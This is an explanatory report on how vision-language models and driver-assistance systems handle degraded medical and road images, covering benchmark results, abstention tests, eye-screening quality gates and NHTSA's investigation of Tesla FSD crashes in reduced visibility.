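A model that cannot lower its confidence might still be able to flag a bad image to the user. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) asked 16 open vision-language models, five of them medical, to rate the quality of images from MediMeta-C from 1 to 5. They then gave the models the clean images again, adding a sentence to the prompt about where each image came from or who took it. The table shows how much the average rating changed.

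| Change | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Image pixelated | −20.6% |
| Image brightness altered | −0.8% |
| Prompt mentions an old device | −14.7% |
| Prompt mentions a world-class institution | +17.2% |

One sentence about the equipment or the hospital thus changed the ratings almost as much as pixelation, which lowered them more than any other corruption did. The models were given the image itself, and it was the same each time. Old scanners do tend to produce worse images, so knowing a scanner's age could help someone who had not seen the image estimate its quality.

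The content of the added sentence may not have mattered much for InternVL-8B. Its ratings of one set of mammograms rose by an average of 95.6% across all the added sentences, including unflattering ones, such as a statement that a medical student took the image. Ratings from MedGemma's two versions fell by almost 38% when the prompt mentioned an old device.

Some damaged images got better ratings than clean ones. Ouaari and colleagues added impulse noise to mammograms, turning scattered pixels black or white, and two InternVL models raised their ratings by about 31%. The researchers suggest that the models mistook the specks for calcium deposits, which appear in many mammograms, but they did not test this explanation. A quality check built on these models would favour the noisy mammograms.

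Models also use the rating scale differently. On clean images, average ratings ranged from 1.5 for one LLaVA model to 4.0 for MedGemma-27B. With that LLaVA model, a cutoff of 3 would reject most clean images. Each model would therefore need its own cutoff, and probably one for each imaging type, since clean mammograms averaged about 2.5 and clean retinal cross-sections 3.6. MedGemma-27B responded most consistently to damage, rating pixelated retinal photographs 68% lower than clean ones.

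Specific questions about image quality are somewhat more informative than ratings. In *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) put 2,600 such questions to 23 models in the MedQ-Bench benchmark. The questions cover whether an image is clear, what is wrong with it, and how bad the fault is.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 82.5% |
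| GPT-5 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.1% |
| People without expertise | 62.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 57.2% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 50.9% |
| Random guessing | 37.9% |

All three medical models in the test did worse than people without expertise, and one, BiMediX2, did worse than guessing. Medical knowledge evidently doesn't enable a model to recognise bad images. Newer models were not always better. On the yes/no questions, GPT-5 got 82.3% right and the later GPT-5.4 got only 64.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

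Mild faults were the hardest to judge. The models answered 72% of questions correctly when the image had no fault, 56% when the fault was mild and 67% when it was severe. These figures combine all the question types, so the 67% doesn't measure how often a model would detect a severe fault. For example, a model may notice that a scan is damaged but name the wrong fault. If models often miss mild faults, though, a model asked to check quality would tend to warn only once the fault was severe.

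### Brain scans with the tumour taken out

In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether a model recognises that it cannot make a diagnosis. They used MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had a glioblastoma (a cancer that starts in the brain) and half had a metastasis (a tumour that has spread there from elsewhere in the body). Tissue tests had confirmed each diagnosis. The models received each scan as a series of slices and had to answer with one of the two diagnoses, or with "UNSURE" if the evidence was ambiguous or insufficient.

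Khoramfar and colleagues then removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The remaining slices were as sharp as before but no longer contained the marked evidence. Each patient had a contrast scan, in which an injected dye makes active parts of the tumour stand out, and a T2 scan, which highlights water and therefore swelling. The table shows how often each model answered "UNSURE".

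| Model | Contrast scan, complete | Contrast scan, tumour removed | T2 scan, complete | T2 scan, tumour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 41.1% | 10.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.3% | 68.9% | 28.9% | 98.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.3% | 23.9% | 34.4% | 72.2% |

All four models responded to the missing evidence, some strongly, which is much better than the flat confidence curves of many small models would suggest. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 76.1% of the contrast scans. A smaller version of MedGemma also usually named a disease when Wang, Zhang and colleagues covered a skin lesion.

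To check whether "UNSURE" was the right answer, Khoramfar and colleagues gave 30 of the shortened scans to a neuroradiologist who did not know the diagnoses. The neuroradiologist answered "UNSURE" for all 30. With only 30 scans, the true share could be as low as 88%, but that is still far above the share of contrast scans for which most of the models answered "UNSURE".

Khoramfar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4 was simply reluctant to decline. They repeated the experiment with more explicit guidance to answer "UNSURE" when the evidence did not allow a definite diagnosis. With the tumour removed, the model then declined to diagnose 80.0% of the contrast scans and 97.8% of the T2 scans. It declined complete scans about as often as before, so the guidance did not make it more cautious in general. But it still gave a diagnosis from the contrast scans of 18 of the 90 patients (20%),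 although no slice showed the marked tumour.

It is unclear why contrast scans caused more unfounded diagnoses. One possible reason is that the models had more left to look at, since the tumour and swelling took up a median of 39% of the slices in contrast scans and 55% in T2 scans. The prompt may also encourage a guess, because it implies that every patient has one of two tumours. A radiologist who received a scan without a visible tumour would probably ask whether some of it was missing.

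The brain-scan experiment shows that several models can decline to answer when the slice containing the evidence is missing, but it doesn't show that they would do so for a scan ruined by motion. Models may be better at recognising that a sharp image shows no tumour than that a noisy image could be hiding one. In Hao and Floresca's study, for example, MedGemma gave a diagnosis for every blacked-out skin image.

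The experiment also found uncertainty that the models' answers did not express. When Khoramfar and colleagues reversed the order of the slices in complete T2 scans, GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 14.4% of patients and MedGemma for 48.9%. When they swapped the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt, MedGemma changed its answer for 67.8%. In these and similar tests, GPT-5.4 never changed an answer to "UNSURE". A hospital could run each scan with its slices in both orders and send it to a doctor if the answers differ. Khoramfar and colleagues did not test this rule, and it would miss any case in which the model makes the same mistake both times.

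### Quality gates in eye screening

Some eye-screening products check the quality of a photograph before they grade it for diabetic eye disease. These products use vision networks, not vision-language models. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised one of them, IDx-DR, in 2018 to screen patients without a specialist reading the images. If the photographs are not good enough, IDx-DR reports that their quality is insufficient instead of giving a result.

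Rejecting images as unreadable has drawbacks, as Google found when clinics in Thailand tried its eye-screening system. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system rejected about a fifth of the images as ungradable. Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms that were not dark enough. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, and some of those photographs looked readable to the nurses.

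If a fifth of the images fail, more than a fifth of patients can be affected. When a clinic takes one photograph of each eye and refers anyone with at least one failed photograph, between 20% and 40% of patients are affected, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs fail.

Rejecting an unreadable image prevents a false all-clear, but it helps the patient only if someone then gets a readable one. In the cost rule for declining, $D$ has to include the journey to another clinic and the chance that the patient never goes. A clinic can lower $D$ by darkening the room and retaking the photograph immediately. Letting the system grade worse images would also reduce referrals, but its designers would need to test how many more errors it makes on them.

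### What is known about harm

The benchmark studies used archived images and nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so they contain no case of a patient harmed by a misread poor image. They show that models can misread such images, but not how often this happens in clinics or how often a doctor catches the error.

Regulators' adverse-event databases are a poor way to fill that gap, because they contain only events that someone noticed and reported. If a model calls a blurred scan normal, the mistake may be discovered months later as a late diagnosis, and the report may not mention image quality. A small number of reports would therefore be weak evidence of safety. A hospital could learn more by storing each image with the model's answer and having specialists regularly re-read a sample of the worst images.

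## Do driving models know when the camera view is unreliable?

In driving research, vision-language models describe the road scene, answer questions about it and propose actions such as braking. Some also output a planned path or steering commands. Many driver-assistance systems on the road today use perception networks, which locate lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in each frame and pass the positions to separate planning software. These networks cannot report that the view is too poor, so car makers need a separate function, such as Tesla's degradation detection, to warn the driver. Researchers test vision-language models for driving on recorded or simulated drives, not in cars that use these systems.

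### Good scores from a black image

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests vision-language models on corrupted driving images. They took 200 scenes from DriveLM, a set of questions about recorded drives, and asked 12 models 1,261 questions, for example about how another vehicle was moving or what the car should do next. They then repeated the questions with 15 corruptions, such as fog, darkness and lost frames, and with completely black images.

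Corrupting the images hardly changed most models' scores. On perception questions, GPT-4o averaged 35.4 out of 100 with clean images and 35.3 with corrupted ones. People's scores on the same questions fell from 47.7 to 38.3, and their scores on questions about the car's own movement fell from 69.5 to 54.1. Corruption appeared to affect the models less than it affected people.

The results on black images suggest another explanation. The table shows accuracy on the perception questions, which were multiple choice with three options. People got 93.3% of these right with clean images.

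| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The steady scores under corruption are therefore not evidence of robustness, since several models did as well without the picture. Models could often guess how an object was moving because the questions named the camera and the object's position in the frame. In DriveLM, "going straight" was also the right answer to about 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement.

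Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still replied "Going ahead" under every corruption. If it did so for all the perception questions, its 50% score means that "Going ahead" was still the right answer to half of them, and GPT-4o's 59% was only nine points better than always giving that reply. Xie and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer, taking this as a sign that the image contained enough evidence, but this would also favour questions GPT-4o could guess.

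Open-ended questions had a similar weakness. GPT-4o scored 75.8 on planning with clean images and 73.2 with black ones, since advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any scene. The grader, another language model, gave high scores to plausible explanations whether or not they came from the image.

On black images, two models in the table scored below the 33% expected from guessing. They may have declined to answer, which counts as an error here.

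### Recognising the damage without using it

When Xie and colleagues told the models in the question that the image was corrupted, most became less accurate, and some replied that they could not tell how an object was moving. Xie and colleagues interpret this as awareness of the corruption, but the models could have been reacting only to the wording of the question.

Asking a model to name the corruption is a better test of whether it notices the damage. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly about 70% of the time for weather and 71% for motion blur, but when asked a different question, LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "Going ahead" whatever the damage. A model can therefore recognise a bad image without taking it into account in its other answers.

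The gap was even wider in a competition based on DriveBench. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning system in the driving-language track scored 100% on questions about corruption but only 60.4% overall in the final phase. On multiple-choice perception questions it scored 53.1%, well below the unmodified baseline model's 78.6%. The scoring covered the correctness and quality of answers, but not confidence or abstention, so a team gained nothing by making its system decline to answer when it recognised a bad image.

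*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) tests whether models abstain when they lack the evidence to answer. Its benchmark, DriveAnswer, includes each question twice, once with the views needed to answer it and once with some of them missing. For example, a question about movement may come without the earlier frames that would reveal it. The images themselves are not degraded. Five models answered in 30% to 71% of the cases where they should have abstained. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% of the movement questions correctly when it had enough evidence, but it handled only 1% correctly in both versions, answering with the evidence and abstaining without it.

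Training on such pairs reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's unsupported answers from 50.7% to 1.7%. Its accuracy when it had enough evidence rose from 54.8% to 84.2%, so it had not simply learned to decline more often. However, it may have learned to detect missing frames or cameras, which would not help when every frame is present but foggy.

### Accuracy and confidence under glare

In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) measured confidence as well as accuracy in three general models and two driving models, DriveFusionQA-4B and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5-10B, which can also plan a car's path. Their four question sets cover French driving-theory tests (DrivingVQA), objects around the car (NuScenes-QA-mini), distances and directions (STRIDE-QA Bench), and spatial reasoning from one camera (Open Spatial Reasoning, which has only 50 questions).

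They applied four corruptions to every image:

- Glare adds a bright spot at a random position.
- Fog blends in a pale haze that ignores distance, unlike the fog that Fauzan and Surya measured in metres.
- Motion blur smears the image horizontally over 15 to 34 pixels.
- Lens occlusion blurs two to four oval patches.

Glare lowered accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini (1,117 questions) more than any other image degradation tested. Each table cell gives the value for clean images, then the value for images with glare.

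| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% → 29.5% | 0.495 → 0.634 | 0.670 → 0.600 | 92% → 93% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% → 29.8% | 0.547 → 0.633 | 0.635 → 0.551 | 93% → 93% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% → 37.2% | 0.295 → 0.404 | 0.647 → 0.521 | 74% → 78% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% → 36.4% | 0.238 → 0.220 | 0.616 → 0.549 | 59% → 58% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% → 45.1% | 0.191 → 0.219 | 0.517 → 0.552 | 69% → 67% |

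The last column is a rough guide to average confidence, which Mammen and colleagues do not list. A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE), and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-E4B likely are, because their ECEs are very large. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence therefore probably stayed above 90% while its accuracy fell by almost 13 points.

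The AUROC column is for a different signal, VAUQ, which combines the model's entropy with the image's contribution to the answer. VAUQ estimates that contribution by masking the visual tokens that received the most attention. If the model mostly attends to the glare itself, the score may measure the contribution of an empty white patch.

DriveFusionQA-4B shows why the two signals need separate checks. Under glare, VAUQ became worse at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.616 to 0.549, even though accuracy rose slightly, by about 12 questions, and ECE improved. A developer who checked only accuracy and ECE would miss this decline. Alpamayo's AUROC rose under glare, so glare does not always weaken the VAUQ score.

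On the driving-theory questions, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Given DriveBench's results, this is weak evidence of robustness, because the models may answer many of these questions from knowledge of traffic rules, and Mammen and colleagues did not test the questions without images. Even on clean images, the uncertainty score was nearly useless for these questions, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.57.

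### Making the model look harder

Visual evidence augmentation is meant to improve how a model uses an image without retraining. It uses the model's own attention to find relevant regions and emphasises them before the model answers. Mammen and colleagues found that the effect depended on the model and the questions. On NuScenes-QA-mini under glare, the method raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 5.4 points, less than half of the drop glare had caused. It lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the same set in all five conditions, including clean images.

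Confidence estimates did not always improve when answers did. Alpamayo gained 6.7 to 7.8 points on the driving-theory questions, but its ECE, Brier score and AUROC all got worse. The method usually takes less than a second, but it took about three seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA Bench, a long delay in a moving car.

### Real fog, rain and snow

Corruptions added by software leave out much of what bad weather does to a road scene, so several benchmarks use real recordings. *AD2-Bench* (2025) has 10,000 road images taken in adverse conditions, with 70,000 question-answer pairs. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (2026) provides 509 dashcam-style clips that people have annotated with descriptions, weather and hazardous events.

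Comparing accuracy across weather and lighting conditions can be misleading because the right answers change too. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six open models yes/no questions about real road photographs. LLaVA-OneVision got 93.1% right at night, 78.7% in clear daylight and 70.6% in rain. It probably scored highest at night because some questions, such as whether to switch on the headlights, are easier to answer then.

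SmolVLM was also biased toward answering "no", which its overall accuracy of 66.7% doesn't show. It was right 85.8% of the time when the correct answer was "no", but only 43.8% of the time when it was "yes". In a car, this bias could mean missed warnings.

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can tell what is observable. Each model received a camera image from a drive through real fog, rain, sleet or snow, along with overhead views from radar and lidar (a laser sensor). Some questions asked whether an object was fully, partly or not at all observable with a given sensor. On the camera questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 63.8% of the time and GPT-5 48.8%. Gemini's lead may be inflated because Yan and colleagues also used Gemini to refine the labels, although people checked the questions afterwards.

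Yet when asked for a safe fallback action, Gemini chose correctly 99.8% of the time and GPT-5 92.2%. Yan and colleagues conclude that models can recognize that they should be cautious but can't identify exactly what is risky. The scores are weaker evidence of this caution than they seem, because a model that always picked the most careful option could score just as well.

### When the model's reading sets the speed

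*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn a model's view of the conditions into physical limits. The model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting in a front-camera image. Software then converts the surface label into a friction coefficient $\mu$ (0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow) and the other labels into a visibility score. Lower friction means slower cornering and a longer assumed braking distance, and poor visibility increases the following distance.

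Braking and steering share the available grip. If $a_x$ is the acceleration along the road, $a_y$ the sideways acceleration and $g$ gravity, the controller must keep

$$\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2}\le \mu g$$

On a bend of radius $R$ without braking, $a_y=v^2/R$, so the highest possible speed is $\sqrt{\mu gR}$.

In simulation, the adaptive system completed all 198 test runs. It stayed an average of 24 metres behind the car ahead on a clear day and 48 metres on the darkest night. The model gets a new image every two seconds and takes about 1.2 seconds to process it, while the controller updates 20 times a second. A change that appears just after an image is taken could therefore take about 3.2 seconds to affect the limits, and a car at 90 km/h travels 80 metres in that time.

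The labels don't include a confidence level, so the controller treats an uncertain "dry" label the same as a certain one. If the model labels snow as dry, the assumed friction is four times the true value and the speed limit in a bend is twice what it should be. At 60 km/h, the controller would calculate a braking distance of about 18 metres, but the car would need about 71.

The mathematical safety guarantee holds only if the reading of the road is right. One comparison system kept the same safety rules but always assumed a dry road and a clear view. On snow, it completed only 6 of 18 runs with bends and no car ahead, and 9 of 18 runs in which the car ahead braked hard.

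We don't know how often the model would mislabel the weather on a real road. Before extra training, it labelled the weather correctly in only 57% of images. Training raised this to 99.8%, but the training and test images came from the same simulator. A dirty lens or low sun could also spoil the image when knowing the conditions matters most.

A more cautious design would assume the lowest friction of any surface to which the model gives a substantial probability. If the model gave "dry" a probability of 0.85 and "snow" 0.15, the car would drive as if on snow. The design would fail if the model gave "dry" 0.99 on a snowy road. Measuring wheel slip could catch the mistake without relying on the model's confidence, but only once the car was already on the snow.

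## What happened when driver-assistance cameras could not see the road?

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone to detect the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating crashes in which glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras' view while FSD was engaged. These crashes are evidence about how well Tesla's system detects degraded camera views, but they don't show how vision-language models report uncertainty.

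### The crash in Arizona

In November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 in Arizona and blocked the left lane. Johna Story, 71, got out of another vehicle to help direct traffic around them. A 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged then struck and killed Story. KQED reports that Arizona police put the first collision just after 5 p.m. on 27 November, while NHTSA dates the fatal crash to 28 November. The sun is about to set at that hour, and according to Carscoops, video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead.

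Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* notes that sun glare had also impaired drivers' vision in the earlier accident. But a person who is dazzled usually knows it and can slow down. NHTSA's public summaries of the investigation don't include a timeline of what the Tesla detected or what alerts it gave before this crash. Story's family sued, and Tesla settled on undisclosed terms, so no court ruled on the cause.

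### From four crashes to nine

US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. In response to four such reports, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 that covered about 2.4 million vehicles. The broad allegation was that the system's controls failed to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility.

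On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. By then it had counted nine crashes, including one that caused a death and one that caused an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also describes the alleged defect more specifically, as a failure of FSD's degradation detection to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. It usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would finish by September 2027.

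The engineering analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, NHTSA's estimate of all the Teslas that have ever had FSD activated in the United States. The count is not limited to cars with a known fault. It has grown since 2024 partly because it includes newer model years.

Calculating FSD's crash rate in poor visibility requires knowing how far people drove with it in those conditions, not just that there were nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather or visibility, so even a full answer would not show how often FSD crashes per mile in fog.

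The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

### What the system is supposed to notice

Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. At the same time, it developed degradation detection and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The function has to detect when the cameras no longer provide enough information and alert the driver in time to take over.

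In this investigation, NHTSA uses "reduced visibility" only for conditions that the vehicle cannot overcome. These are fog, airborne dust, and glare that remains after the camera adjusts its exposure. Ordinary rain and darkness do not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency joins the two failures with "and/or" and doesn't say how many crashes involved each. The remedy depends on which failure occurred. If the system did not detect glare, for example, it needs better detection, but if it detected the glare and alerted the driver too late, a lower alert threshold might be enough.

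Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and didn't warn the driver in time. The public documents don't give FSD's internal confidence, so it is unclear whether the software had high confidence that the road was empty or registered some uncertainty but didn't report it to the driver.

An alert that comes just before impact is of little use. If $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ its deceleration under braking, the distance it needs to stop after it enters fog is

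$$d=v\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{alert}}+t_{\text{driver}})+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where the three times are the delays before the system recognises the fog, issues the alert and gets a response from the driver. Suppose these take 1, 0.5 and 3 seconds at 108 km/h. The car travels 135 metres before it brakes and, at a deceleration of 7 m/s², another 64 metres before it stops. If the alert comes one second before impact, only 30 metres remain. Even a driver who braked instantly would still hit the obstacle at about 79 km/h.

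### Tesla's update

Tesla submitted its official report of the Arizona crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day, it began developing an update to degradation detection. The timing suggests a connection, but NHTSA does not state one. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. An earlier alert could have changed how those crashes unfolded without preventing them. Tesla did not identify a likely effect in the other six, which suggests that the update left much of the problem unsolved. Nine crashes are too few to estimate what share of future crashes the update would affect.

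Tesla also says it changed the cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

### What a full account would need

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. They show which facts the agency considers necessary to judge the warning system, but they are not findings. The table lists some of the requests from NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

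| Information requested | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Time from the first sign of an obscured view to detection, alert and disengagement | Whether the driver had time to respond |
| Confidence threshold for each alert | How sure the system must be before it warns |
| True and false positives and negatives, for two versions of the "Vision Failsafe" | How many poor views it misses and how many false alarms it gives |
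| Maximum distance for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the car could stop within the distance it could see |
| Alerts before each crash, and the time from the last one to impact | Whether the warning failed or the driver did not respond to it |
| Conditions the system cannot recognise | Which failures would give no warning at all |

Each of these numbers would need to come with the software version, because Tesla updates FSD. NHTSA also asked for the number of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust. A system could have a very low overall error rate if almost all its test drives were in clear weather.

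NHTSA has also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and has requested any studies of how the change affected drivers. A silent yellow message seems easier to miss, especially for someone looking at the road instead of the screen, but Tesla may have found that the original alert went off too often or alarmed drivers unnecessarily. The public documents don't establish either possibility.

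NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each matched what the system can do. One was Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". The regulator is concerned that drivers may not have known that the conditions exceeded FSD's abilities or that they were responsible for stepping in. In a 2025 email about a different feature, the director of the investigating office warned that Tesla might be encouraging drowsy people to use FSD (Topka, 2025). A drowsy driver would need an earlier and more noticeable warning than an alert driver would.

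One of NHTSA's requests concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla gave it to the agency in the first phase of the investigation, and NHTSA now wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments. It considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) that the document almost certainly contains analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. That is possible, but the title is weak evidence because the document could also be a proposal by engineers who favoured radar, or a collection of cases that Tesla used to improve its camera software.

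### Answers that the public cannot see

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to reply to all 24 of NHTSA's requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us", alert thresholds, individual crashes and false braking. The requests about detection times, the change of colour and the error counts kept the August deadline.

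By early December, there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or the end of the investigation, though Tesla may have answered confidentially. In December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of its first reply (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). A later reply has no public version because the confidentiality request covered all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The regulator may therefore know much more about the alerts than outsiders do.

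### The case for cameras alone

Tesla argues that adding radar to cameras can make the system worse. In messages to Electrek, Musk wrote that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. When the two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which reading to use. Acting on a false radar reading may cause unnecessary braking, but radar adds little if the software ignores it whenever the camera shows a clear road.

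Musk conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no suitable radar existed at the time. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, replies that such radars have been common for years.

Fog scatters car radar much less than visible light because the radio waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. Radar also works in sun glare, and it measures distance and relative speed directly. Its usual weakness is coarse detail. A radar beam 4 degrees wide spreads to about 10 metres at a distance of 150 metres, nearly three traffic lanes, which makes it hard to tell a stopped car from a sign beside the road. A 1-degree beam covers about 2.6 metres at that distance, less than one lane.

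Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and shows the shape of objects in much more detail than ordinary radar. It works in darkness, but fog and dust scatter its light much as they scatter visible light, so it would help more on an unlit road than in thick fog.

A simple model shows what Musk's argument depends on. Suppose a camera and a radar each estimate the distance to the car ahead, with independent random errors whose standard deviations are $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$. If the software gives more weight to the more precise sensor, the error of the best combined estimate is

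$$\sigma=\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_r^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

Under these assumptions, the combined error is always smaller than either error alone. With a camera error of $\sigma_c=1$ metre and a radar error of $\sigma_r=2$ metres, it is 0.9 metres. If glare raises the camera's error to 10 metres, the combined error rises to only about 2 metres.

The software has to detect the glare, though. If it still assumes a camera error of 1 metre, it gives the camera 80% of the weight, and the combined error grows to about 8 metres. A car with radar therefore also needs to detect when its camera is degraded. Real radar can also report obstacles that don't exist. The model leaves out these phantom obstacles, which are the stronger part of Musk's case.

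### Can better cameras remove the glare?

Tesla's other answer is to improve the camera data its software receives. During an April 2025 earnings call, it said it had developed a breakthrough called "direct photon counting". In its summary of the first phase of the investigation, NHTSA reports Tesla's claim that this eliminates degradation from glare.

The claim is partly plausible if the term means that the software uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. An ordinary picture has 256 brightness levels, while a sensor with 12-bit readings has 4,096. If an object differs from the bright haze around it by 0.2% of the full range, that difference is half a level in the picture but about 8 levels in the raw readings. Processing could therefore erase an object that the raw readings would preserve.

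Raw readings cannot restore detail where glare has saturated the sensor, and they cannot remove photon noise or the effects of fog and dust. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, covers only glare.

NHTSA has asked for test results, and has asked which hardware versions can use photon counting and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. A convincing test would compare the same cars on the same roads with photon counting on and off, and would count late warnings as well as missed objects.

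### Crashes in cars that had radar

Radar did not prevent an earlier fatal crash in poor viewing conditions. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, drove under a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Brown detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. The car had both a camera and radar, but Musk said that the radar filtered out objects that looked like overhead signs to avoid false braking.

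The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crash on the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had allowed Brown to rely on it too much. NHTSA closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. Neither investigation attributed the crash to a blinded camera. Autopilot was not designed to detect crossing traffic reliably, so a clearer view might not have prevented the crash.

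Poor light matters more in NHTSA's investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The agency opened the investigation in April 2024 after two fatal crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night. These cars also combine cameras and radar. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 129,000 cars and noted that poor lighting may limit the system's performance.

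Darkness was only one possible cause of the crashes. NHTSA also found that Ford had designed the system not to respond to reports of stationary objects when the car was traveling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more, because false detections are a risk at long distances. A system designed this way can ignore a correct detection. The documents from the upgrade established that BlueCruise was in use and that both crashes happened at night, but not that darkness caused them.

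A more recent official inquiry, from September 2026, concerns openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners can add to their cars. Opening an inquiry does not establish a defect or a cause.

### The cost of a false alarm

Tesla could catch more poor camera views by making degradation detection more sensitive, but this would also cause more false alarms. Suppose a car drives for 30,000 minutes a year with FSD engaged, and its cameras have a poor view for 30 of them. The table compares two hypothetical settings. The sensitive setting catches 90% of the minutes with a poor view and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. The strict setting catches 60% and gives a false alarm in 0.1%.

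| Setting | Bad minutes caught | Bad minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 27 | 3 | 300 | 8% |
| Strict | 18 | 12 | 30 | 38% |

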